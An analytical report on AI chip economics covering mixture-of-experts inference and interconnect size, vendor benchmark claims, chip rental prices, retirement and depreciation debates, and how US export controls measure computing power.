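DeepSeek R1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights. When a server handles many users at once, their tokens together use nearly all the experts, so the chips must read almost the entire model to produce one token per user. In FP8, each of eight H200s has to read 84 GB, which takes 17 milliseconds and limits every user to about 57 tokens a second. If 32 H200s share one copy of the model, each reads 21 GB in 4.4 milliseconds, and the limit rises to about 229. (Guessing several tokens ahead and checking them together can raise both limits.)

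However, the chips now have to send each token's data to the right experts and collect the results. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* counts about 120 of these exchanges for each token that R1 produces. For K3, which sends 3,584 numbers to each of 16 experts in 92 layers, the traffic per token is roughly

16 × 3,584 × (1 byte out + 2 bytes back) × 92 ≈ 16 MB

If each chip handles 64 users, every expert is on another chip and results return in 16 bits, a chip sends and receives about 1 GB to give each user one token. An ordinary 400-gigabit network link takes 20 milliseconds to carry that much, which would limit each user to 50 tokens a second before any calculation. Hopper's NVLink takes about 2.3 milliseconds and Blackwell's takes 1.1. A program can hide short transfers by calculating while the data travels, but this is harder with a 20-millisecond transfer.

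Hopper's fast links connect only eight chips in a standard server, and K3 needs 32. NVIDIA's H200 setup avoids most of the traffic over the slower links between servers by putting a quarter of the layers on each server, so the servers only pass results from one to the next. But every token must go through all four servers in turn, so the extra chips let the cluster serve more users without giving any of them faster answers. Moonshot's launch post, *Kimi K3*, recommends systems with at least 64 accelerators because the model runs more efficiently when more of them share fast links.

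*Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated K3 in 192 configurations and found that communication took 89.4% of the time on average. That average includes many poor configurations, since the slowest took more than 15 times as long as the fastest.

SemiAnalysis's comparison of the GB200 and B200 nearly isolates the effect of domain size. Both systems use Blackwell chips and ran DeepSeek R1 in FP4, but the fast links join 72 chips in the GB200 system and eight in the B200 system.

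| Tokens per second for each user | 72-chip advantage per chip | 72-chip advantage per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.15× | 1.01× |
| 75 | 1.35× | 1.19× |
| 100 | 2.23× | 1.96× |
| 125 | 4.39× | 3.87× |
| 150 | 3.30× | 2.91× |
| 200 | 1.30× | 1.15× |
| 250 | 0.97× | 0.85× |

The large domain helps most at moderate speeds, which many chatbots and reasoning models use. At low speeds, eight chips can read the whole model in time, and each read serves a large batch of users. At very high speeds, the system can serve so few users that there is little data to send.

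Smaller models also benefit less from the 72-chip racks. Quilici and colleagues found that ordinary B200 and B300 servers delivered more performance per dollar than the racks on the 432-billion-weight MiniMax M3, although this was partly because the racks lacked well-tuned software for the model.

Most training does not need a large domain either. No user is waiting for the next token, and all the text is available in advance, so a program can process huge batches and send data while it calculates. Industry experts told IFP that a penalty might appear only in the largest pretraining clusters, with well over 100,000 chips. Slower links still reduce speed somewhat, as the 12.5% speedup from sending smaller numbers between Hopper chips showed.

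### The claim that the GB200 is 30 times faster

NVIDIA based its 30-fold claim for the GB200 over the H200 on a model about the size of GPT-4 that had to answer each user quickly. In December 2025, IFP broke the figure down:

| Adjustment | Divide by | Advantage left |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's claim | – | 30× |
| Remove the benefit of FP4 | 2 | 15× |
| Give the H200s an equally large fast domain | 3.5 | 4.3× |
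| Compare per dollar instead of per chip | 2.5 | 1.7× |

IFP got the networking factor from NVIDIA's own chart, in which the H200's throughput drops sharply as a model spreads over more than 8, 16 and 32 chips. The three drops are from 24 to 17 tokens a second, 11.5 to 8.5, and 5.5 to 3. Together they leave

17/24 × 8.5/11.5 × 3/5.5 ≈ 0.29

of the original throughput, a loss of about 3.5 times. At four tokens a second per user, NVIDIA's own data puts the GB200's advantage at 5 times instead of 30. After the adjustments for FP4 and price, nothing is left of it.

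The price factor of 2.5 looks too large. In IFP's own figures, a B200 server rents for $35.40 an hour and an H200 server for $22.58, a ratio of 1.6. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB200 costs 13% more to own than a B200, which would bring the ratio to about 1.8. Using 1.8 leaves an advantage of about 2.4 times.

More importantly, the networking adjustment assumes a large H200 system that NVIDIA does not appear to sell. The experts IFP consulted estimate that Blackwell's advantage per dollar over real eight-chip H200 servers is 2.5 to 5 times for typical large mixture-of-experts models.

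Benchmarks in 2026 found larger gaps. SemiAnalysis had criticised NVIDIA's claim in 2024 for comparing a worst case for the H200 with a reasonable case for the GB200. But in *InferenceX v2*, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) ran DeepSeek R1, used a well-tuned H100 system as the baseline, and concluded that NVIDIA had promised too little. SemiAnalysis later compared the B300 with the H100 in *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX*, and NVIDIA published its own AgentX results for the GB300 and H200.

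| Model | Chips | Measure | Newer chip's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, 75 tokens/s per user | GB200 and H100 | Per chip | up to 55× |
| DeepSeek R1, 116 tokens/s per user | GB200 and H100 | Per chip | up to 98× |
| DeepSeek R1, 40 tokens/s per user | Blackwell and Hopper | Per dollar | 9.7× |
| Qwen3.5 | B300 and H100 | Per dollar | 12× |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GB300 and H200 | Per dollar | up to 10× |
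| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GB300 and H200 | Per megawatt | up to 15× |
| Kimi K3 | GB300 and H200 | Per megawatt | up to 80× |

On another benchmark, AgentPerf, NVIDIA reported a 20-fold advantage per megawatt for the GB300 over the H200, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*.

Several of these figures overstate the newer chips' advantage. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, which is too little to hold R1's 671 billion weights in FP8, so they have to use slow links to other servers. Eight H200s can hold the weights. The highest ratios also come from speeds near the older system's limit, where it can serve very few users. A tester can make the ratio almost as large as they like by choosing a speed closer to that limit.

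Rubin's results show how much this choice matters. NVIDIA reports up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300 on AgentX, at 160 tokens a second per user. But in NVIDIA's results for DeepSeek R1 on MLPerf, an industry benchmark, Rubin was only 1.75 times as fast per chip, with 72 Rubin chips producing 1.18 million tokens a second and 288 GB300s producing 2.71 million.

Software also accounts for part of the gap. StorageReview reports that the GB300's speed on one DeepSeek R1 test rose by a factor of 2.77 between two rounds of MLPerf. The H200's single-server result on R1 had not changed for four months because it was already close to its theoretical peak. For K3, Hopper still needs its own tuned kernels, and Quilici and colleagues note that neither NVIDIA nor vLLM's developers had prioritised them.

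IFP's networking factor is well supported. In SemiAnalysis's test, the 72-chip domain delivered up to 3.87 times as much per dollar, though only around one speed. The range of 2.5 to 5 also fits the earlier Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 results, where each token cost nearly three times as much on an H200 as on a B200. But the range is too low for large models at higher speeds, where an H200 can cost around ten times as much to use. Near parity is realistic mainly for slow services with few long conversations.

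Hopper's small domain is partly a product decision. In 2023, NVIDIA marketed a switch that could join 256 Hopper chips with NVLink, and the DGX GH200 system that used it. It now describes the switch as supporting eight chips. IFP speculates that NVIDIA disabled larger domains in the firmware, and suggests that Chinese companies might be able to build them from H200s and switches that export controls do not cover. In 2020, Google linked two eight-chip A100 servers into a 16-chip domain. Some of Hopper's disadvantage may be reversible, but it is unclear whether an owner could do the same with Hopper without NVIDIA's help.

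### Chips built for one stage or one model

Prefill leaves much of a chip's memory bandwidth idle, while decode leaves much of its arithmetic capacity idle. Large operators therefore run the two stages on separate groups of chips, and chipmakers can design a chip for each. A prefill chip can use slower, cheaper memory, and NVIDIA announced one, Rubin CPX, in September 2025. Splitting the stages can also extend the life of older GPUs. An H200 offers about as much bandwidth per dollar as a B300, so an operator could keep its H200s for decode and buy newer chips for prefill.

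The risk is that the balance of work between prefill and decode changes. In AgentX, the median input is 140,000 tokens, but a server with enough memory could reuse 99.2% of it from earlier steps, leaving only about 1,100 tokens for prefill. If a company bought prefill chips for long documents and its customers switched to coding agents, those chips would have far less work, whereas the company could move ordinary GPUs to decode.

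Some companies put the memory on the processor itself for very fast decode. Cerebras' CS-3, which uses a whole silicon wafer as one chip, reads 21,000 TB a second, about 1,100 times Rubin's rate. It can serve a 70-billion-weight model faster than any eight-GPU server, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. But each wafer has only 44 GB of this memory, so holding all of K3's weights there would take 36 wafers. Groq also uses on-chip memory, and NVIDIA now offers a Groq system alongside Rubin for the fastest responses.

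Software lets GPUs do some of this work. Normally, a GPU starts and stops thousands of kernels as it produces tokens, and the delays add up when it serves one user. TileRT combines the kernels into a single program that keeps running. On eight B200s, it produced 340 tokens a second for GLM-5, a 744-billion-weight model, compared with 181 for the fastest conventional setup. It can serve only one user at a time, so it suits customers who will pay extra for speed. The Chinese companies Xiaomi and Z.ai already use it on GPUs they own. SemiAnalysis argues that this flexibility is a major advantage of GPUs, because an operator can switch them to another job through software, while changing a fleet of specialised chips takes months.

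Specialisation also makes it harder to keep up with new models. Between K2.5 and K3, Moonshot replaced most of the attention layers with a different kind, changed how the experts work and adopted a new activation function. GPUs could run K3, but programmers had to write new kernels for it. TileRT needs a new design for each architecture and supports only a few models. Compilers for specialised chips face the same problem.

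Hardwired chips are at the greatest risk of losing their value. Etched builds the operations of transformers, the standard design for language models, into its Sohu chip. Taalas builds particular models into silicon. Hardwiring saves the time and energy a GPU spends fetching instructions and, if the weights are in the circuits, reading weights from memory. The value of a chip built for one model depends on how long customers want that model. The chip could stay useful for years in a product that needs only basic speech or translation, but a better model could make it nearly worthless for general use within months. An old GPU can still run the better model slowly, or train another one.

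Cheaper chip design would make a specialised chip's short useful life easier to accept. Moonshot reports that K3 designed a chip for a tiny model in 48 hours without human help. In simulation, the chip produced more than 8,700 tokens a second. It covers only 4 square millimetres and uses a 45-nanometre process, which is far behind current manufacturing, so the result is weak evidence of what a chip for a large model would cost. Even if AI cuts the design time to days, a company would still have to pay for manufacturing and wait for the chips, and the model they were designed to run could be out of date by the time they arrived.

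## Rental prices, running costs and retirement

Once a company has bought a chip, whether it is worth running depends on what it can still earn, what it costs to run, and whether a newer chip would make better use of the same electricity. The purchase price doesn't affect this decision. An H100 can be much slower than a B200 and still earn more per hour than it costs to run.

### When to retire a chip

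At a site with spare power, the owner should keep a chip running as long as

rent × share of hours rented > electricity + upkeep

An H100 rented for $3.28 an hour on 7 September 2026, according to the trading platform Ornn (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). IFP lists a maximum power draw of 10.2 kilowatts for an eight-chip Hopper server and 3.5 kilowatts for a V100 server. The table assumes that cooling adds 30% to these figures, that electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and that repairs and staff cost 20 cents per chip per hour.

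| Per chip, per hour | H100 | V100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $3.28 | $0.47 (late 2025) |
| Electricity | $0.17 | $0.06 |
| Upkeep | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Left over | $2.91 | $0.21 |
| Share of hours it must be rented to break even | 11% | 55% |

The H100 is far from retirement by this test. The V100 is closer, mainly because upkeep costs do not fall when rental prices do. A V100 that sat idle half the time would lose money.

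Where power is scarce, an old chip also takes up electricity that a new one could use. The owner should replace it if

extra yearly income from the same power × years the advantage lasts > price of the new chip − resale value of the old ones

For a B200, the price can be estimated from its rent. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site, says that cloud companies recover the cost in about nine months. At the $8.92 an hour it quotes for early December, that implies roughly $59,000 per chip. One B200 uses as much power as 1.4 H100s. At Ornn's September prices:

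- 1.4 H100s earn 1.4 × $3.28 = $4.60 an hour.
- One B200 earns $6.75 an hour.
- The gain is $2.15 an hour, or about $18,850 a year.
- The B200 repays its price in about 3.1 years.

If each H100 sold for $10,000, the payback time would fall to about 2.4 years. Either way, the owner would be relying on the B200 to keep its advantage for years despite NVIDIA's yearly releases. In an empty slot, a B200 would repay its price in about a year, before running costs, because it would not replace any H100s. An owner with both an empty site and a site full of H100s would do better to fill the empty one first.

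The result is sensitive to rental prices. If the B200 rented for its December price of $8.92 and the H100 still rented for $3.28, the wait would be only about 1.6 years. Replacement would also pay off much sooner for a company that serves large models at high speed, because newer systems can produce ten times as much per megawatt for that work.

Hourly rents are a poor guide to income over several years. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2026 that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion and brings in $40 billion a year. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared this with the contracts that builders have disclosed. Huang's figure, equal to $40 million per megawatt a year, matches CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months, but five-year contracts paid only $9.7 million to $18.7 million. An H100 at September's hourly price brings in $22.5 million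 per megawatt of server power, more than a new system on any of those five-year contracts. This does not make the H100 the better chip, because a fair comparison would use the same contract length for both.

Chips also break. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes training on 16,384 H100s, during which faulty GPUs interrupted the job 148 times in 54 days and faulty GPU memory another 72 times. If each fault had destroyed a chip, the loss would be about 9% a year, and 57% of the chips would survive six years. The actual loss is presumably lower, because many chips work again after a restart or repair. Age alone doesn't seem to make chips fail quickly either. Google was still running TPUs that were seven or eight years old at full utilisation in late 2025, according to the research firm Alpine Macro, quoted in Ma's *What happens to old AI chips?* (2025).

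### The cost of matching a new cluster

Someone choosing between old and new chips for a training cluster cares about arithmetic per dollar. IFP made this comparison with eight-chip servers. An H200 server does 16 quadrillion FLOP/s (petaFLOP/s) in FP8 and rents for $22.58 an hour. A B300 server does 36 in FP8 or 108 in FP4 and rents for $41.24. Per dollar of hourly rent:

- H200: 16 ÷ 22.58 = 0.71 petaFLOP/s
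- B300 in FP8: 36 ÷ 41.24 = 0.87
- B300 in FP4: 108 ÷ 41.24 = 2.62

The H200 therefore has 81% of the B300's price-performance when both use FP8, and 27% when the B300 uses FP4. IFP's estimates for whole clusters are lower, at about 70% and 20%, because slower servers also need more networking and energy.

IFP assumes that networking costs about the same for each chip, whatever its speed. It takes 2.25 H200 servers to match one B300 server in FP8, so the H200 cluster needs 2.25 times as much networking. Suppose the B300 cluster costs 100 units, which IFP divides into 71 for servers, 19 for networking and 10 for energy. An H200 cluster of equal speed then costs:

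- Servers: 71 × 2.25 × (22.58 ÷ 41.24) = 87
- Networking: 19 × 2.25 = 43
- Energy: 10 × 2.25 × (10.2 ÷ 15.1) = 15

The total is 145, so the H200 cluster has 69% of the B300 cluster's price-performance. This is why IFP found that the H200 cluster would cost around 50% more. The same method works for the other chips in IFP's list.

| Old chip and the B300 format it must match | Servers per B300 server | Price-performance from rent alone | Servers | Networking | Energy | Total cost | Price-performance of the cluster |
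|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200, FP8 | 2.25 | 81% | 87 | 43 | 15 | 145 | 69% |
| H200, FP4 | 6.75 | 27% | 262 | 128 | 46 | 436 | 23% |
| A100, FP8 | 7.2 | 52% | 136 | 137 | 31 | 304 | 33% |
| V100, FP8 | 36 | 30% | 233 | 684 | 83 | 1,000 | 10% |

For FP4, this gives 23% rather than IFP's 20%. The difference may come from rounding or from the extra layers of switches that IFP adds as clusters grow.

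The V100's rent looks tolerable, but connecting 36 servers in place of one would cost more than the servers themselves. Such slow chips could use a cheaper network, so 10% is probably too low. An owner who already has the V100s and their network could ignore both costs, but the electricity alone would cost 83 units, nearly the full price of the B300 cluster.

The FP4 comparison assumes that training speeds up as much as peak rates do. Measured speeds imply a gain of only 28%, which would give the H200 cluster about 54% of the B300's price-performance. A developer with H200s is therefore at a disadvantage without FP4, but a much smaller one than the fivefold gap that IFP's lower figure implies.

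At the prices in IFP's report, the H200 provided about 70% as much FP8 arithmetic per dollar of rent as the B200. At Ornn's September 2026 prices, $4.56 for an H200 and $6.75 for a B200, it provided 66%. The older chip had become a slightly worse deal because its rent had risen relative to the B200's.

### Four years at the frontier

IFP found that chip generations served frontier training for about four years. The H100 came out in September 2022, so if Hopper follows that pattern, its use in frontier training would end around late 2026. When IFP published its report in December 2025, most recent frontier models whose hardware was known were trained on Hopper chips, and none were trained on Blackwell.

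The models of 2026 fit this timetable but are a weak test of it. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra with NVFP4, which saves time only on chips with FP4 circuits, so the move to Blackwell had begun. But neither model is among the most capable, and the companies with the strongest models rarely disclose which chips they used. IFP notes that Google trains on its own TPUs and that Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium, so NVIDIA's release dates have little bearing on some of the leading models. The four-year figure is also an average over only a handful of generations.

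Most buyers also get less than four years of use at the frontier, because the four years are counted from a chip's release. IFP estimates that companies installed about 900,000 H100s and H800s (a version of the H100 for China) by the end of 2023, then 2.5 million H100s and H200s in 2024 and 160,000 in 2025. About 70% of these chips went into service in 2024. If Hopper left the frontier at the end of 2026, a typical Hopper chip would have spent two or three years in frontier use. To justify a longer life in a company's accounts, the chip would have to earn money from other work afterwards.

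### The dispute over depreciation

Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it, which is called depreciation. A $59,000 chip costs $9,800 a year over six years, or $19,700 a year over three. A company that chooses six years reports $9,800 more profit per chip in each of the first three years than one that chooses three, and $9,800 less in each of the next three. Total profit over the six years is the same, but if the chip is worthless after three years, the first company's early profits were too high.

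Ma reports that Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, estimates that large technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Burry called stretched depreciation schedules "one of the most common frauds in the modern era."

NVIDIA argues that as chips age, they move from frontier training to inference and then to general scientific computing. In CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, accepts that this could justify a useful life of five or six years even if a chip lasts only one or two at the frontier. But he says it requires enough buyers for the old chips, and NVIDIA's data-centre sales of more than $115 billion a year are far larger than the traditional market for used ones. Each group of buyers must also absorb one generation before the next arrives,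 and new generations now arrive every 12 to 18 months. Kshirsagar compares this to Tesla's price cuts on new cars, after which used Teslas lost 25–30% of their value in a year.

Most companies also rent AI services instead of running their own chips, and a used H100 is useless to a buyer who lacks the power, cooling and expertise to run it. Kshirsagar argues that the companies able to buy old chips are largely the ones trying to get rid of them. There may be a few other buyers. Yardeni Research, also quoted by Ma, points to networks that link unused chips in homes, offices and universities, but it could not determine how many GPUs they include.

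CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, depreciates them over six years. In November 2025, its chief executive, Michael Intrator, told CNBC that all of its A100s were booked. He also said that when a customer's contract for a batch of H100s expired, CoreWeave quickly rented them out again at 95% of the original price. These reports are better evidence than a forecast, but they come from a company whose profits depend on its depreciation schedule, and the 95% figure covers only one batch.

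Alpine Macro gives three reasons to expect AI chips to have long lives. New software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch, a larger number of old chips can often replace a smaller number of new ones for inference, and Chinese demand exceeds supply, with buyers using a black market to get around bans. The software argument is weakened by the fact that better software also makes new chips faster. The inference argument is weakest for large models that must answer quickly.

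Demand for open models, which anyone can download, may also keep older GPUs useful for longer. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) argues this, and finds that the cheapest suitable open model completes a task at about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one. Running an open model on rented, fully used chips costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens, though few companies keep their chips fully used. An H100 owner can rent to anyone who wants to run an open model, whereas a closed model runs only where its developer chooses. Ornn has an interest in an active rental market.

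### Testing both sides with prices

Rental prices in December 2025 seemed to support the critics. An H100 rented for $2.10 an hour, down from a peak of more than $8, and an A100 rented for $1.35, according to the index firm Silicon Data. Kshirsagar concluded that rents had fallen to running costs plus a small margin.

The figures do not support that last step. On the assumptions in the first table, running an H100 costs 37 cents an hour, so a rent of $2.10 leaves $1.73. Upkeep would have to be nearly ten times the assumed 20 cents to use that up. A provider that leases its building pays more, and no provider rents out every chip every hour. But a chip is worth running as long as its rent exceeds its running costs, even if the money left over never covers the purchase price.

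Rents seem to follow memory bandwidth, which sets the speed of decode, more closely than peak arithmetic. That could explain the small gap between H100 and A100 rents, which Kshirsagar also took as a sign of collapse because an H100 costs about three times as much as an A100 to buy.

| Comparison | Ratio of rents | Ratio of memory bandwidth | Ratio of peak rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 to 80 GB A100, December 2025 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 3.2 (16-bit) |
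| H200 to H100, September 2026 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| B200 to H100, September 2026 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 (FP8) or 5 (FP4 to FP8) |

Three pairs of chips are too few to prove this, and memory capacity rises along with bandwidth, so their effects are hard to separate. But one would expect this pattern if inference customers set the price, and it would explain why the A100 has held its value better than one would expect from its arithmetic speed.

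Rents then rose. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September 2026, although before late 2025 most of the industry had expected Hopper rents to fall considerably as Blackwell chips arrived. On Ornn's index, an H100 cost $2.69 an hour in early August and $3.28 on 7 September, a rise of 22% in a month. 정 notes that the price moved between the middle of the $2 range and just over $3 within those 30 days, so one day's figure should not carry too much weight. The December and September figures also come from different indexes, which may count different contracts.

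Resale prices also rose. An index from Barkr, a firm that tracks sales of used GPUs, rose 18% between July 2024 and March 2026. Over the same 20 months, a six-year depreciation schedule would write off 28% of a chip's original price. The index compares each model with itself over time, so a growing share of newer chips doesn't push it up. However, it starts after the H100's early peak and relies partly on public listings, where sellers may ask for more than they get.

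These prices suggest that the H100's useful life is longer than three years. Four years after its release, it could still earn about $28,700 a year if rented every hour. A six-year depreciation schedule would then leave a third of its original price on the books, which seems defensible at 2026 rents. Burry and Kshirsagar could still be right about later years, since no H100 was five years old by the end of 2026. Older chips provide a longer record. The A100 was more than five years old when it rented for $1.35 an hour, and V100s still had customers at about eight years old.

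Older chips may also be a poor guide to what happens to Blackwell. Companies had installed about 3.1 million Blackwell chips by the end of 2025, after roughly one year of sales, and these chips will reach the used market alongside later, larger generations. Kshirsagar's worry about too many sellers applies more to Blackwell than to the A100, which NVIDIA sold in much smaller numbers.

Dina (2026), in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*, reported that CME, an exchange operator, would list futures on H100 and B200 rents. Futures fix a price in advance, so a cloud company could use them to protect some of its income from older chips if rents fall. Futures prices would also show what traders expect an H100 to earn later, which is better evidence for a depreciation schedule than the latest hourly rate.

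### How a shortage raises the price of old chips

A customer who can choose between an old chip and a new one will pay no more for the old chip than

rent of the new chip × share of the new chip's work that the old one can do

If a new chip rents for $6 and an old one does 45% as much work, the old chip is worth up to $2.70. If a shortage then raises the new chip's rent to $9, and better software for the new chip means the old one does only 40% as much work, the old chip is worth up to $3.60. Its rent can therefore rise by a third even though its relative performance has fallen. A customer who cannot get a new chip may pay even more, because the alternative is not to run the job.

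This appears to be what happened in 2026. 정 attributes the H100's rise to companies that could not get enough Blackwell and Rubin chips. The H200 shows the effect too. Running Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 costs nearly three times as much on an H200 as on a B200 using FP4, so the H200's price would have to fall by almost two-thirds to match the B200 on those models. Yet in September an H200 rented for 68% as much as a B200. Its customers must either have had work that suited it better or been unable to get B200s.

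High rents for old chips are therefore weak evidence that technical progress has slowed or that the chips have kept their relative speed. Rents can also fall quickly once supply catches up, and there were signs of this by late November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11, and Anthropic handed some chips back. Parekh expects American curbs on Chinese companies' remote use of NVIDIA chips to free up more chips.

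Rental price indexes had not turned downward by early December. 中财网 reported that spot rents were stable apart from a small one-off drop, and that Ornn's price for a B200 had risen from $6.38 to $8.92 in three months. SemiAnalysis recorded a milder rise. These rises are compatible with price cuts such as SpaceX's, since even its reduced price was above Ornn's index, and sellers with unsold servers may cut their offers before an average reflects it. NVIDIA is also supporting the market with up to $118 billion in guarantees for its cloud customers.

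The same report also describes a risk that NVIDIA could supply more chips than data centres have the power to run. Cheap new chips and scarce electricity would be the worst combination for older hardware. In the earlier example, if the price of a B200 fell by half while rents stayed the same, replacing H100s would pay off in about 19 months instead of three years. Owners would then remove H100s that still earned far more than they cost to run.

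Falling token prices can also reduce the rent that old chips earn. Phillips (2026) found in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that GPU rents rose during 2026 while token prices dropped, partly because of cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Businesses used more tokens, but growth in their spending slowed sharply. A company that sells tokens has to cover its chip rent from token revenue. If an H100 rents for $3.28 an hour and produces $5 worth of tokens in that time, a 40% cut in token prices reduces its revenue to $3, which is less than the rent. A B200 that rents for $6.75 an hour and produces $15 worth would still bring in $9. The company would give up the H100 first, unless its owner lowered the rent.

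## How rules count computing power when formats change

A legal limit keeps its definition until someone amends it, while chip rental prices adjust within weeks when a better chip comes out. AI rules and proposals use four main units to count computing power, and a faster number format affects each one differently. The last column of the table shows what happens when a B300 switches from FP8 to FP4.

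| Unit | What it limits | Change from FP8 to FP4 on a B300 |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | Total operations used to train a model | None |
| FLOP/s | Speed of a chip or cluster | 3× |
| Total Processing Performance (TPP) | Speed multiplied by the length of the numbers | 1.5× |
| H100-equivalents | Size of a cluster | None or 1.5×, depending on the definition |

### Total Processing Performance

American export controls rate a chip by its TPP:

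TPP = peak rate in trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers multiplied

The peak rate excludes sparsity and counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. When a chip supports several formats, the exporter must use the one that gives the highest TPP. An H200 does 1,979 trillion operations a second in FP8, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. A B300 reaches 5,000 × 8 = 40,000 in FP8 and 15,000 × 4 = 60,000 in FP4, so its legal TPP is 60,000.

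| Chip | FP16 rate × 16 | FP8 rate × 8 | FP4 rate × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2,000 | – | – |
| A100 | 4,992 | – | – |
| H100, H200 | 15,824 | 15,832 | – |
| B200 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| B300 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the number format, so it stays the same across formats as long as halving the bit length doubles the speed. This was true through the B200, which has the same TPP in all three formats. It is not true of the B300 and Rubin, which are disproportionately fast in narrow formats.

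How far the H200 lags behind the B300 depends on the measure:

| Measure | H200 | B300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 4.8 | 8 | 1.7 |
| FP8 rate (trillion FLOP/s) | 1,979 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 60,000 | 3.8 |
| Fastest native rate (trillion FLOP/s) | 1,979 | 15,000 | 7.6 |

If FP4 speeds up training on a B300 by about 28%, as measurements on B200s imply, the real ratio for training is about 3.2. TPP comes closer to that ratio than the fastest native rate does, though partly by luck. But TPP overstates the B300's advantage for decode, which depends on bandwidth.

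The choice of number format also affects comparisons between countries. IFP estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026 if Blackwell chips ran in FP8, and 49 times as much if they ran in FP4.

When the two numbers in a multiplication have different bit lengths, the US definition of TPP uses the longer one. If a chipmaker used the efficiency gain that DeepSeek expects from multiplying FP4 by FP8 to make a chip a third faster, the chip's TPP would also rise by a third, even though half of its inputs would be shorter.

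### American export rules on older chips

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published in the Federal Register that October, set the basic thresholds, replacing a more complicated test. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. The thresholds are lower for chips with a high TPP for their area. The A100, at 4,992, is just over the main threshold. The V100 needs no licence because its TPP is only 2,000 and its die is large.

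NVIDIA gave the H20 a TPP of 2,368 to stay below a threshold of 2,400. The threshold did not cover memory, and in April 2025 the government told NVIDIA that it would need a licence for the H20 and for any other chip with the same memory or link bandwidth.

The rule that reopened sales of the H200 also limits memory bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to export some chips to China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 meets both limits easily, while a B200 exceeds both. AMD's MI325X, the other chip the bureau names, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so the bureau seems to have set the limits around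 it.

Exporters must also meet several other conditions:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out.
- Exports will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them.
- The buyer screens its customers, including those who use the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory tests samples from every shipment.
- Total exports of the chip to China and Macau, measured in TPP, are at most half of what American customers have received since it went on sale.

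Under the last condition, exporters could apply to send 500,000 H200s to China if American customers had received a million. The number of B300s those chips would equal depends heavily on the unit: 132,000 by TPP, 198,000 by FP8 rate and 66,000 by fastest native rate.

Support for a number format can also determine whether a chip is eligible. IFP discusses the B30A, a proposed Blackwell chip for China that President Trump declined to approve in 2025. With half the computing power of a B300, it would have a TPP of 20,000 in FP8 and 30,000 in FP4, and a bandwidth of about 4,000 GB/s. It would meet both limits without its FP4 circuits, and a version with half the computing power of a B200 would meet them even with FP4. Chips must already be on sale to qualify, so NVIDIA cannot design a new one to fit the limits.

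Companies can also use chips without importing them. In guidance from May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep applying for licences when supplying companies headquartered in China or Macau, even if those companies operate elsewhere. In November, its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the controls to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to such companies. It also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

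Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12 million TPP for a single data centre or several that work together as one. The table shows the largest number of each chip that stays within that threshold, with rates in quadrillions of operations per second.

| Chip | Chips within the limit | FP8 rate | Fastest native rate | Memory bandwidth |
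|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 2,403 | – | 750 | 4,806 TB/s |
| H200 | 757 | 1,498 | 1,498 | 3,634 TB/s |
| B200 | 300 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 2,400 TB/s |
| B300 | 200 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,600 TB/s |
| Rubin | 85 | 1,488 | 2,975 | 1,632 TB/s |

A TPP limit divided by the bit length gives the permitted operations per second, so halving the bit length doubles that rate. But the B300's faster FP4 circuits count toward the limit even when the chip is used to train in FP8. A limit that allows 300 B200s allows only 200 B300s, which together provide a third less FP8 computing power. Older chips have a larger advantage in decode, where the H200s allowed under the same limit can read 2.3 times as much memory per second as the B300s, although their smaller scale-up domains make some of that bandwidth hard to use.

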